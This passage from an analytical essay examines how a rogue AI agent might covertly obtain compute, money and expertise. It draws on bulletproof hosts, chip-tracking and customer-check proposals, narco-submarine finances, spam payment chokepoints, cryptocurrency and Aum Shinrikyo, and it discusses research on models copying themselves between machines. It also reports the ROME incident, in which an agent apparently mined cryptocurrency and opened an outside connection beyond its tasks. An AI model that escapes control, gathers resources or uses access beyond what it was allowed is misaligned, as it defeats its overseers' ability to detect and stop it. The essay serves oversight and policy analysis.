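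The state police of Rhineland-Palatinate investigated for years, monitoring the bunker's data traffic and using undercover officers. On 26 September 2019, about 650 officers carried out a raid. They arrested Xennt and others and seized hundreds of servers. The thick walls didn't protect the bunker, because it stood in a country with a working police force and drew its power and network connections from outside.

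Prosecuting the operators was harder than raiding the site. In December 2021 the regional court in Trier convicted eight people of forming or belonging to a criminal organisation and sentenced Xennt to five years and nine months. It did not convict them of assisting the roughly 249,000 crimes that prosecutors had tied to the servers, because it could not establish that they knew about the individual acts. Deliberate ignorance was therefore a partial defence even for this notorious host. An ordinary cloud company that unknowingly rented a server to a rogue agent would presumably have a complete defence.

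### What MaxiDed's records revealed

Dutch police shut down MaxiDed, a bulletproof host, in May 2018 and seized its databases. Arman Noroozian and colleagues analysed them in *Platforms in Everything* (2019), the first study of a major bulletproof host to use the host's own internal data. They linked about seven years of order, customer and payment records to outside sources on abuse, then examined where an intervention could have hurt the business.

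MaxiDed owned very little. It was a marketplace where merchants offered servers from hundreds of legitimate hosting companies, many of which did not know who the final customer was. If one of those companies cut off a server after complaints, MaxiDed had plenty of others to offer. Noroozian and colleagues found an oversupply of servers and few points in the supply chain where pressure would have worked.

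Over its lifetime the company took in about $3.4 million and kept roughly $280,000 as profit, or about 8 per cent. Noroozian and colleagues concluded that raising its costs even slightly might have made the business unsustainable, and that the other way to stop it was to take down the platform, as the police did.

This result applies only partly to AI. A spammer can use almost any server, but an agent needs one with suitable AI chips, which far fewer companies own. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute suits oversight because it is detectable, excludable (suppliers can refuse to provide it) and quantifiable, and because very few companies make the chips. MaxiDed's margins also suggest that a bulletproof host would struggle to buy AI servers that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each and that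 police could seize at any time. A bulletproof host with many AI chips of its own therefore seems unlikely. A reseller between the agent and a respectable cloud company seems much more plausible, and MaxiDed's suppliers failed to notice that arrangement.

### Sanctions on bulletproof hosts

Governments sanctioned several such hosts in 2025. In February the United States, Britain and Australia jointly sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company whose servers the LockBit ransomware gang had used, and Dutch police seized 127 of the company's servers in Amsterdam the same week. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries and its owners in May, and the US Treasury sanctioned Aeza Group, based in St Petersburg, in July. In November the same three countries sanctioned Media Land, also based in St Petersburg, and the Treasury sanctioned Hypercore, a British company that Aeza had used to get around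 the July sanctions.

Sanctions make it illegal for banks, cloud companies and network operators in those countries to deal with a named firm. This raises a host's costs, and Noroozian and colleagues thought hosts were vulnerable to cost increases. But sanctions apply to named firms, and a firm can easily change its name. The security company Recorded Future found that Stark Industries had started to move its operations under a new brand before the EU measures took effect. Investigators also have to identify a host before it can be sanctioned, and they usually do so because its customers attacked somebody. An agent that used a server only to think and plan would leave no victims to complain, so nobody would have a reason to sanction its host.

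On the day of the Media Land sanctions, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies published *Bulletproof Defense* (2025), guidance for internet providers and network defenders. It recommends sharing lists of malicious addresses, monitoring traffic for connections to them, and checking new customers' identities. It also warns against blocking too broadly, because bulletproof hosts mix their machines with lawful infrastructure.

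### Copying, and the security of smaller clouds

An agent that took over other people's machines would not need a bulletproof host or any other willing provider. The evidence on whether agents can do this has changed since the studies that Uuk and colleagues graded. In May 2026, Air and colleagues found that language models could copy a working model, without human help, between test machines that the researchers had deliberately made vulnerable.

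Air and colleagues acknowledge that this is far from an escape. Each target had a single, simple flaw and none of the defences that real systems have. The researchers told the agents which machine to attack, whereas an agent at large would have to find one, a step that Air and colleagues say is probably the main bottleneck. Few servers on the open internet have suitable chips. The leading closed models in the test could not copy themselves because their weights sit on their developers' servers, so they moved an open-weight model's files instead. A rogue frontier model would have to steal or recreate its weights before it could move to another machine. Air and colleagues expect these barriers to fall as small models improve and more servers acquire AI chips.

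In September Thickstun told the Associated Press that fears of a takeover would feel more realistic if there were theoretical evidence that models could replicate on other systems. By then there was practical evidence that small models could, but this does not rebut Thickstun's main point, which was about the strongest models. What an escaped agent could do would depend heavily on whether it was a small model or one of the strongest, and for now the weaker models are the ones that can move easily to other systems.

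MindStudio reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the AI company Safe Superintelligence and formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in a short post that the next agents to go rogue successfully will try to take over a "neocloud" to run more copies of themselves. Neoclouds are cloud companies that rent out AI chips and are smaller than giants such as Amazon or Google. Sutskever said they have limited cybersecurity. He urged them to strengthen their defences substantially and urged companies with strong security models to help.

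Good evidence supports the first half of the warning. From April to July 2026, Nanos and colleagues, who rate cloud companies for the research firm SemiAnalysis, examined 32 clusters from 25 providers in depth. They found "quite a few dead simple vulnerabilities", some of them publicly known for more than three years. In the worst cases, one customer could have reached another's data, and the exposed customers included banks, AI laboratories and a national intelligence agency. The providers fixed the problems within the testers' 90-day deadline. Because the testers chose which companies to examine and also sell research on the industry, their findings are best read as proof that serious gaps existed, not as an estimate of how common they are.

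The second half is a prediction, and the incident behind it does not support it very directly. OpenAI's agents targeted Hugging Face to get the answers to a test, not to find somewhere to run. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on getting those answers.

Changes in the market are nonetheless making the warning more relevant. Burch and Margulies (2026), writing for an investment firm's research arm, report that most AI compute comes from the giants and from established neoclouds such as CoreWeave, but that many much smaller companies are entering the market, including the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer. Companies this new to the business are unlikely to have a team watching for unusual customers. A few large hosts could agree on how to spot a rogue agent, but the more small hosts there are, the easier it would be for an agent to find one that doesn't follow the agreement.

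### Customer checks for cloud compute

Banks in most countries must verify who their customers are and report suspicious ones. Governments have been trying for some years to extend these know-your-customer checks to cloud companies.

The American effort began in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Department of Commerce to make US cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who rent servers. The aim was to stop foreign hackers from using American data centres. In October 2023 President Biden added a requirement that cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Commerce proposed a rule covering both in January 2024, but had not issued a final version when Trump, back in office, revoked Biden's order in January 2025. That removed the basis for the training reports but left the 2021 order on identity checks in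 place.

The proposed identity checks would record a name, an address and a means of payment for each foreign account. An agent would need a person or company to hold the account, which would give investigators somebody to question. But the proposal covers only foreign customers, so it would not reach an agent using an American's account, with or without the owner's knowledge. Nor would it reach an agent on a compromised machine, where the only customer on file is the victim. The checks also would not show what a rented server is running.

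The training reports would have revealed almost nothing about a covert agent. Biden's order generally required them for models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. An eight-chip H100 server performs at most about 8 × 10^15 a second, so it would take around 400 years to reach that threshold. The agent would also mostly be running a finished model, whereas the requirement covered training.

Most proposals for checking compute customers would miss a small agent, because they were meant to catch people building dangerous models. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed checks only above a high level of compute, which would spare ordinary customers the paperwork. California's SB 1047 would have required operators of large clusters to check any customer who bought enough compute to train a model covered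 by the bill, and to be able to shut that customer down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A threshold low enough to include one server would cover a small agent's host, but also a great many universities, start-ups and hobbyists. Nobody has published a convincing way to distinguish between them using only the amount of compute.

Some binding rules on identifying customers already exist. Sanctions law forbids American companies to serve listed persons, so large cloud firms screen their customers against the lists. The US Department of Commerce runs a scheme, set up in 2024, that lets approved operators of foreign data centres import advanced chips more easily if they disclose their customers, meet security standards and accept inspections. The European Union's NIS2 directive makes companies that register internet domain names collect and verify their customers' details, but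 places no equivalent duty on companies that rent out servers. China's cybersecurity law requires real names for network access and several other online services, and the big Chinese cloud companies apply the requirement to their customers.

American export controls were written for goods that cross a border, so they don't clearly cover a customer abroad who rents a chip in another country and receives no goods. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in September 2024 to extend the controls to remote use, but the Senate did not act on it before that Congress ended.

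### Proposals for tracking chips

Tracking starts with the hardware instead of the customer. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved large numbers of them. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because nobody keeps a reliable count of where the chips are.

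Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to change this. As introduced, the bill would require location verification for export-controlled chips and would require exporters to tell the Department of Commerce when they learn that a chip has been diverted. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also recommended exploring location verification.

*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, 2024) describes a way to check a chip's location by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies with a digital signature that only it can produce. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives a time *t* after the server sent the message, the chip can be at most *c* × *t* / 2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply after 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres. In practice the limit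 is tighter, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed. An owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look further away than it is, but can't make it look closer. The check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret key and replies from elsewhere.

Nvidia opposes mandatory controls built into its chips, and in August 2025 it rejected "kill switches" and back doors as a danger to security. But in December 2025 it described an optional service that data centre owners can install to monitor the condition and location of their chips. Nvidia has customers on both sides of the debate over such features, and Chinese regulators summoned the company in July 2025 over suspected tracking features.

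Location data gives export authorities most of what they want to know, but it is much less useful for finding a rogue agent. A rented server in Virginia that runs an agent's covert project is where its owner says it is, so it would pass every location check. Location data would help mainly with hardware that the authorities have lost track of, such as a smuggled server in a warehouse. An agent's accomplices might also prefer to keep a server in a place like that.

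Yonadav Shavit proposed a more intrusive scheme in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were working on, and inspectors could later check whether the snapshots matched the owner's account of a training run. Inspectors could then learn about what a chip computes, rather than only its location. But Shavit designed the scheme for governments verifying each other's large training runs, so, like the cloud rules, it is aimed at thousands of chips training a model rather than a couple of chips running one.

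All of these schemes would also take years to cover the chips in use, because a new legal requirement would apply mainly to new hardware. For example, the A100, which ran the smaller models in the test by Air and colleagues, went on sale in 2020.

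## Money and how a hidden project is paid for

Renting two H100 chips around the clock costs about $44,000 to $70,000 a year at the prices that Air and colleagues give. Two chips are enough to run one copy of the larger open-weight model in their test. A small covert project might therefore need less money than many small businesses. The harder parts are probably getting money regularly and paying suppliers without attracting questions. Among human projects, Colombia's drug-smuggling submarines show most clearly what plentiful money can do.

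### FARC's submarines

FARC fought the Colombian state from 1964 until a peace agreement in 2016, and cocaine paid for much of its war. In the 1990s radar and sea patrols began to catch the speedboats that smugglers relied on, so smugglers turned to vessels that travel at or below the surface. The FARC case study in *Designing Danger* (Jacome, 2016) describes how the group moved, through a long process of trial and error, from disposable speedboats to reusable submarines able to carry more than 10 tons.

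Ramirez and Bunker (2014), in *Narco-Submarines*, a collection of essays for a US Army research office, divide the vessels' development into three phases. Until about 2004, builders experimented. The first vessel authorities seized, in 1993, was a seven-metre craft of fibreglass and wood that could carry up to two tons but could not fully submerge. In 2005 and 2006, builders settled on a few similar designs, mostly low-profile vessels, which float with little showing above the water. From 2007, designs became more standard, and one vessel could carry up to 10 tons for about 3,200 kilometres. Large submarines that could dive turned up in Ecuador in July 2010 and at Timbiquí, in Colombia, in February 2011. Ramirez and Bunker saw no clear evidence that a fully submersible vessel had ever operated successfully, so the capacities of the most advanced models are estimates.

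Published costs for one vessel range from under $1 million to more than $10 million, mainly because people use the word "submarine" for very different things. Ramirez and Bunker's figures separate them:

| Vessel | Estimated cost | Cargo |
|---|---|---|
| Container towed underwater by another boat | $250,000–500,000 | 2–5 tons |
| Low-profile vessel | $750,000–1 million | Up to 10 tons |
| Semi-submersible | About $1 million | 2 tons |
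| Full submarine | $2–4 million | Up to 10 tons |
| Unfinished submarine found at Facatativá in 2000 | $10 million | 150–200 tons, if completed |

Stryker writes in *Narcosubmarines* that FARC's vessels can cost more than $10 million, but the only vessel with a price that high in Ramirez and Bunker's record is the one at Facatativá. Small Wars Journal's *The Subaquatic Frontier of Drug Trafficking* (2025) gives a range of $1 million to $2 million, which fits the common types better. Estimates for similar vessels can differ by a factor of two. Colombian officials put the cost of a submarine that could carry eight tons at around $4 million, according to The World's *Smuggling drugs in submarines* (2011), while Ramirez and Bunker give about $2 million for the Timbiquí submarine, which had the same capacity. These figures mostly come from officials inspecting seized vessels, and nobody has published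 a builder's accounts.

START reports that Jacome credits FARC's success to its people, influence, safe havens and culture of learning, as well as its finances. Some of the first builders worked in city workshops and moved their vessels to the shore by truck. From 2005, builders worked in mangrove swamps near the sea, in remote areas where FARC and other armed groups were strong. The American Foreign Policy Council reports that a vessel takes between three months and a year to build. In a town, neighbours and police would have had time to notice it, and the authorities did find the Facatativá submarine before its builders could finish it.

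### Who built them

Jacome credits FARC with the submarines, and some politicians went further. *A Maritime Threat Assessment of Sea Based Criminal Organizations and Terrorist Operations* quotes US congressman Ted Poe, who told the House of Representatives in May 2011 that, according to intelligence, FARC made them.

Guerrero's *Narcosubs* gives a different account, drawn partly from Colombian Supreme Court rulings on extradition. Builders were often independent of the people who owned the cocaine. One builder said in a plea bargain that he showed prospective buyers blueprints and told them about his earlier successes. The head of one organisation financed construction sites in Colombia and Ecuador but took no part in the building. A mechanical engineer and craftsmen who knew wood and fibreglass did the work, and an outside fibreglass supplier checked that the hulls were watertight. Guerrero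 thinks many small groups, with little reason to cooperate, combined local boatbuilding skills with parts that anyone could buy. This would explain why even vessels from the same yard differed.

Both accounts may be partly right, since FARC could have controlled the swamps and rivers while specialists built semi-submersibles for whoever paid them. According to Small Wars Journal, the 2022 arrest of Óscar Moreno Ricardo, known as the "King of the Semi-Submersibles", revealed a network of specialised builders. FARC had made peace six years earlier, so the trade clearly did not depend on FARC alone.

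The disagreement affects what we can learn about funding from the case. If one organisation had been in charge, it would have had to pay for years of failed designs from a single budget, which the authorities might have been able to cut off. In Guerrero's version, a builder needed only enough money for the next vessel, and a buyer supplied it.

### How many losses a project can afford

Smugglers lose many vessels and continue. A voyage pays on average if

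(1 − *q*)*V* > *C*

where *q* is the chance of seizure, *V* is the cargo's value to its owner and *C* is the full cost of the voyage. The owner pays *C* whether or not the vessel arrives, but receives *V* only if it does.

A figure for *q* comes from June 2012 testimony, reprinted by Ramirez and Bunker, by the head of the US task force that tracks smuggling in the region. The task force had documented 214 voyages by semi-submersibles, and the authorities had disrupted 45 of them, or 21 per cent. Other estimates range from roughly 10 per cent, which the American Foreign Policy Council attributes to the US Drug Enforcement Administration, to one in four at best, according to Small Wars Journal.

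Ramirez and Bunker value the Timbiquí submarine's eight tons of cocaine at $150 million to $200 million. The vessel cost about $2 million, but the owner also had to buy the cocaine and pay the crew. Suppose the total cost, *C*, was $20 million, a round number chosen only for illustration. At the lower cargo value, the average voyage would then bring in 0.79 × $150 million, or about $118 million, almost six times its cost. The owner would lose money on average only if *q* rose above 1 − *C*/*V*, or 87 per cent. The owner might sell the cargo to a partner in Mexico for much less than its American price, but even at half that price the threshold would be 73 per cent. StrategyPage's *Submarines* reports that some gangs have since moved to smaller vessels carrying one or two tons, and treat the loss of one as a cost of doing business.

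The result depends on the profit margin, not on how rich the smugglers are. MaxiDed, the bulletproof host whose records Dutch police seized, kept about 8 per cent of its income as profit. By the same formula, losing that share of its income would have wiped out the profit.

The formula also assumes that the owner loses one vessel and one cargo. In a covert project, a single discovery might lead investigators to everything else. If *L* is the value of what the owner would lose beyond that voyage, the condition becomes

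(1 − *q*)*V* > *C* + *qL*

With the same numbers, the voyage is no longer worth the risk once *L* exceeds about $470 million. High margins protect a project against losing money, but much less against being found. Smugglers can carry on after publicly losing a submarine because people already know that cocaine is smuggled. If a project depends on nobody suspecting anything, *L* may be the value of the whole project.

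Most secret engineering does not pay for itself. The IRA's mortars and the Zetas' radio network produced nothing to sell, so other income had to cover them, and Aum Shinrikyo drew on the sect's wealth. A rogue agent's project would probably also need money from elsewhere for as long as it lasted, and each payment would give a bank or supplier a chance to examine it.

### The banks behind spam

*Click Trajectories* (2011), a study of the business behind junk email by Kirill Levchenko and colleagues, showed how much can depend on payments. The researchers collected close to a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010. They traced sales of the three kinds of goods they studied (medicines, copies of luxury goods and pirated software) from end to end, recording who had registered the domain names, which companies hosted the sites and which sales programmes the sites belonged to.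 They also attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised and 56 went through, and worked with a card issuer to learn which bank had received each payment.

Spammers could cheaply replace a lost domain name or server because many companies supplied them. Banks were much scarcer, and just three handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. A seller who lost a bank might need weeks to arrange another, since a new bank had to agree to take on a risky customer. Levchenko and colleagues therefore proposed that Western card issuers refuse certain payments to those banks.

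Owners of brands and copyrights made test purchases, identified the accounts that received the payments and complained to the card networks, which pressed the banks to close those accounts. *Priceless* (Damon McCoy and colleagues, 2012) tracked the results over two years, combining its own purchases with data on the complaints. Persistent complaints seriously damaged sellers' businesses, and some sellers struggled to accept cards at all. Others found new banks or screened customers more strictly to keep investigators out, which also turned away real buyers. The method worked best when somebody kept making purchases and complaining, because sellers had time to recover if an account was closed only once.

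A covert project would be harder to disrupt by tracing payments than spam was. Spammers had to advertise to millions of strangers and take card payments from thousands of them, so any researcher could buy something and see where the money went. An agent with one source of income and one server bill would sell nothing to the public. Investigators could still test its suppliers, such as a host that advertises to customers who want no questions asked.

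### What cryptocurrency changed

Bitcoin was two years old when *Click Trajectories* appeared, and few people could buy much with it. Bitcoin lets people send money without a bank. Users hold funds at addresses that don't include their names, and a network of computers records every transfer on a public ledger called a blockchain.

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, explain that generally nobody can freeze an address or reverse a transfer on a cryptocurrency network. Exchanges that turn coins into ordinary money and companies that hold coins for customers still have some control. Issuers of stablecoins, tokens designed to keep the value of a currency such as the dollar, can also freeze their tokens. Marino and Juels note that criminals often find ways around these controls.

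Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency for governments and businesses, estimated that illicit addresses received at least $154 billion in 2025, about 84 per cent of it in stablecoins. Much of the crime has therefore moved to a kind of cryptocurrency that a company can freeze. Two companies, Tether and Circle, issue most stablecoins, so payments still pass through a few firms. These firms can act against an address without knowing who owns it, but they usually do so after somebody has reported a crime.

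Tracing money is much easier than recovering it. In February 2025, North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Two months later its chief executive, Ben Zhou, reported that 68.6 per cent of the money was still traceable and 27.6 per cent had "gone dark", while only 3.8 per cent was frozen. Some seizures are very large, though. In October 2025, US prosecutors moved to confiscate about 127,000 bitcoin, then worth around $15 billion, from the chairman of Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that they accused of running scam compounds. The government already held the coins. Investigators often can't recover money they have traced unless they have the keys that control its address or help from a company that holds or issues it.

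Cryptocurrency weakens the lesson of the spam study mainly for small sums. Bybit's losses drew investigators from around the world, but a year's rent on two chips would be tiny in a market this size. Tracing also usually starts from a known theft or fraud, and a quiet project might involve neither. The agent still has to pay a supplier eventually, and a cloud company that checks its customers can refuse payment from an unknown person in any currency.

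### What the Remote Labor Index measures

If an agent could do paid work, it would not need a large sum of money to start with. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues measured part of this ability in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). They collected 240 real freelance projects that clients had already paid human professionals to do, in fields such as design, architecture, video and data analysis. They gave AI agents the same instructions and files, and human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the results as at least as good as the professional's work.

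In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At this pace, work quality may soon stop being the main obstacle for the strongest models.

The index leaves out most of the work of earning money. The agents did not have to find a client, agree on a price, prove their identity or receive payment. Nor did they have to keep an unhappy client from complaining, although even the best agent failed on more than half of the projects. The score therefore does not measure whether an agent without a legal identity could earn money.

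The leading score also came from a closed model, so an agent using that model would normally work where somebody could watch it. An open-weight model would be easier to run unobserved but would probably score lower.

### The ROME incident

In the best-known case of an AI agent apparently seeking money without being asked, an agent called ROME misused training chips at Alibaba. The only first-hand account is *Let It Flow* (2025), the development team's technical report on ROME.

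Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from a research team's training servers. Some were attempts to reach other parts of the internal network, and some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a network. The team first suspected a configuration error or an intruder, but the alerts recurred at irregular times across several training runs. When the researchers compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, they found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. In one episode, the agent had opened a connection from a server to an outside address, which could have given somebody remote access. The team also found that some of the chips meant for training had been used for mining, although the agent's tasks didn't require mining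 or any of the other flagged activity.

Cryptocurrency mining was easy to spot. *STRIKE* (2026), a classification of cybercrimes, explains that defenders can look for connections to mining pools, in which miners combine their computing power. The mining was also unlikely to have earned much, since Ethereum, the main currency mined on graphics chips, stopped using mining in September 2022.

It is less clear what the episode shows about the agent. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) connected it to safety researchers' warnings about "convergent instrumental goals", intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that would help with almost any final goal. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* described the mining as a side effect of reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards successful behaviour, rather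 than a conscious choice, and said nobody knows what triggered it. *Let It Flow* itself calls the behaviours "instrumental side effects", which could support either reading.

A more sceptical reading is that the agent was not seeking anything. In *sfv's shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter asked why the team blamed the agent and not, for example, a malicious software package it had installed. The commenter argued that the outside connection would have been almost useless to an agent already running inside Alibaba Cloud, but very useful to an attacker looking for chances to mine.

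The team's logs do not rule out that the agent installed a malicious package by accident. They show the agent starting the tool calls that led to the network traffic, but it would have started those calls in that case too. It is also unclear which model was responsible. *Let It Flow* attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning, but describes it in a section on generating training examples, for which the team also used other models.

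The account does not include the amount mined or identify the wallet that was to receive the coins. The wallet would probably be the best evidence of who was responsible. If the agent had created it, the team's explanation would be much stronger, but if it was known from earlier attacks, that would suggest an outsider. Without that information, the incident is weak evidence that an AI agent wanted money, though it is good evidence that ordinary network monitoring can catch this kind of activity.

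### Cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability

Companies and outside evaluators test new models for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that suggest a model could cause great harm. Marino and Juels argue that the mere ability to access cryptocurrency should count as one. Evaluators already commonly include the ability to acquire resources, and Marino and Juels consider acquiring cryptocurrency virtually the same thing, since people can easily exchange it for goods and services. Cryptocurrency could also help an agent copy itself, because copies need compute, which costs money. Some tests of self-replication already check whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet.

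Marino and Juels' second reason is that cryptocurrency lacks the controls that apply to bank money. A bank can freeze an account that an agent misuses and often reverse the payments. An agent using cryptocurrency may be hard to identify, and hard to stop even once identified. They think this creates kinds of harm that would not arise if the agent used ordinary money.

The argument is persuasive about the lack of controls, but it overstates the importance of access. Whether an agent can reach a blockchain depends largely on the tools and network connection that its operator provides. Creating a wallet is also easy for a capable model, so testing only for this would flag nearly all capable models and do little to help evaluators identify the more dangerous ones. An agent can't buy anything with an empty wallet, so a more informative test would measure whether it can obtain, keep and spend money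 without help.

AI agents have a mixed record of keeping money. Marino and Juels describe an agent called Lobstar Wilde that meant to tip somebody $100 but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had tampered with its instructions. A third, Terminal of Truths, held tokens whose value rose above $1 million, but it did so openly and in a wallet that people had given it. An agent running a covert project could not ask for its money back after a mistaken payment, and the payment would stay on a public ledger.

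Marino and Juels recommend testing agents' blockchain abilities before release, building kill switches into the automated contracts that agents set up, and adapting fraud detection to recognise agents. Such detection may become harder as honest use grows. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes cryptocurrency as a way for AI agents to enter the economy, and companies are already building payment systems for them. One standard, x402, lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. Once many agents pay their own bills with their operators' approval, having a wallet will no longer make an agent suspicious, and investigators will need to know which person or company is responsible for it.

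## Expertise, practical skill and hired help

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect, is one of the six cases in *Designing Danger*. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, and offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. It recruited scientists and doctors and spent millions of dollars on weapons, but most of its weapons projects failed, mainly because of problems with skill and organisation.

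### Aum's inner circle

Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, started with a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s and gradually turned his followers into a sect that expected the end of the world. In 1990 the sect ran in Japan's parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. This humiliation apparently led Asahara to decide to hasten the end himself, according to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, an article for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative. The sect worked on biological and chemical weapons, with interruptions, until 1995. Its biological attacks appear to have harmed nobody. Its nerve gas killed people in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The subway attack killed 13 people and injured more than 6,000, according to Fox News.

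Roughly a dozen people at the top did the most secret work themselves, and senior leaders even drove the trucks. Bleek writes that ordinary members staffed the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were helping to make, but do not seem to have taken part in attacks. Very few people therefore understood the whole project, and those who did had committed serious crimes together, so they could not easily leave or talk.

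Because Aum worked in secret, it had to find its experts among people Asahara already trusted. The head of the biological programme had done doctoral research in a neighbouring field and had little practical experience of the work he supervised. Most of the other scientists were young and inexperienced. In the autumn of 1994 the sect tried to recruit experienced weapons engineers from Russia, but failed. A legitimate laboratory with the same gaps could have advertised a job or asked a colleague at another institution. Aum avoided even some ordinary suppliers, apparently because it feared that police could trace the orders.

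Asahara also got poor information. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) reports that the leaders of the weapons programmes often exaggerated their progress to win his favour. No outsider could correct them. Aum twice began large-scale production before it had evidence that its product worked, a mistake that a sceptical reviewer would probably have caught early.

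### How the police disrupted work they did not know about

In the autumn of 1990, Japanese police arrested three of Aum's leaders for fraud over a land purchase. The police did not know that the sect was building weapons facilities on that land. Unaware of this, the sect's leaders took the arrests as a sign that a raid was coming and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities. The biological work did not resume until 1992.

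Global Security Newswire described the police pursuit of Aum as "remarkably lax", but reported that occasional police action led the sect to shelve its programmes several times. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the main study of the case, concluded that "paranoia is an important disruptive factor".

People hiding something often can't tell a routine inquiry from an investigation aimed at them, so a routine inquiry can disrupt them in some of the same ways. A rogue agent might face the same uncertainty when a cloud company asked it to confirm its customer details. But it could react with much less effort than Aum Shinrikyo did, because it would have no buildings to take apart and could stop and restart software within minutes. Aum's experience also suggests that disruption delays a determined group more reliably than it stops one, since the sect resumed its work after each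 interruption and eventually killed people.

### Three accounts of the failures

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a study published by the Center for a New American Security, drew on interviews and correspondence with the sect's former leaders, some of whom were on death row. Japanese investigators had apparently never questioned key members in detail about the biological programme, because they were more interested in the weapons that had killed people. The study emphasises learning above all. Fox News quotes its central argument: "Terrorists need time; time will be used for trial and error". Trial and error is risky because every failed attempt gives somebody another chance to notice. The study attributes Aum's eventual success with nerve gas to persistence, and much of its failure elsewhere to a lack of practical skill.

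In the *Designing Danger* case study, Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016) instead blame the sect's unchecked fantasy, self-imposed ideological limits and capricious leadership. Bleek gives examples of the fantasy. Members travelled to Serbia to search Nikola Tesla's papers for an earthquake machine, and the sect bought land in Australia where it hoped to mine uranium for nuclear weapons.

Bleek's own view is in between. He attributes Aum's struggles about as much to its "often bungling approach" as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a future group might be less inept. His article relies heavily on the study by Danzig and colleagues, and he discloses that he worked on the early stages of that research, so it isn't an independent check on their work.

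These accounts partly explain different things, since Nehorayoff and colleagues wrote about the chemical and nuclear efforts while Bleek concentrated on the biological one. Comparing the sect's chemical and biological programmes helps to separate the explanations. Both had the same leader, beliefs and source of money, but only the chemical programme produced a working weapon. A capricious leader can explain why both programmes wasted so much effort, but not very well why their results differed. Danzig's explanation fits better, because he thought the biological work depended much more on a "hands-on feel" that nobody in the group had. However, two programmes are a very small sample, and different people ran them from day to day.

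Asahara's whims need not have any counterpart in a rogue agent. A shortage of practical skill might, at least for some kinds of work.

### Tacit knowledge

The philosopher Michael Polanyi introduced the term "tacit knowledge" for skill that written instructions do not convey. He summed it up by saying that we can know more than we can tell. Riding a bicycle is the usual example, but much of science also depends on tacit knowledge. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new type of laser. The design had been published, but Collins found no laboratory that had built a working laser from publications alone. Those that succeeded had been in touch with people who already had one running.

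Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a scholar of biological weapons at George Mason University, applied this idea to secret weapons programmes. In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), she argued that the right information and expertise do not guarantee success, because it also depends on less tangible things. Her 2014 book of the same name compares the American and Soviet programmes and the smaller ones of Iraq, South Africa and Aum. She spent two years doing fieldwork in Kazakhstan on the Soviet programme and interviewed people who had worked in it.

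*Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of scholarly reviews of the book, explains that the book follows Collins in distinguishing two kinds of tacit knowledge. One kind can be put into words, but only once people work side by side and one notices what the other is missing. The other is too complex or too unconscious to describe, and people pass it on only through long collaboration. Both kinds are easy to lose. The American and Soviet programmes suffered delays and repeated failures when they moved work between sites or teams, and Aum had similar trouble when it moved operations from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

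### Why secrecy gets in the way of learning

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that hiding a programme makes its science worse, as well as more expensive. Secret programmes tend to choose people for their loyalty, as Aum did, so they often miss the best-qualified ones. They also split up the work to avoid detection, which separates people who need to share what they learn. Where managers rule by fear, staff hide their mistakes, so nobody learns from them. When a site no longer feels safe, the programme moves and loses some of its know-how.

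Learning a practical skill usually involves trying, failing, finding out why and trying again. Secrecy makes each attempt riskier. It also makes failures harder to diagnose, because the person who would recognise the problem is often outside the project.

The managers of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, struggled with this. Its military head, General Leslie Groves, wanted each scientist to know only what his own job required. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the Los Alamos laboratory, insisted on regular meetings where the scientists could discuss the whole problem, and largely got his way. Los Alamos could be fairly open internally because many of the experts it needed worked together at one fenced site, whereas Aum's dozen leaders had no comparable group of experts around them.

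### The Soviet objection

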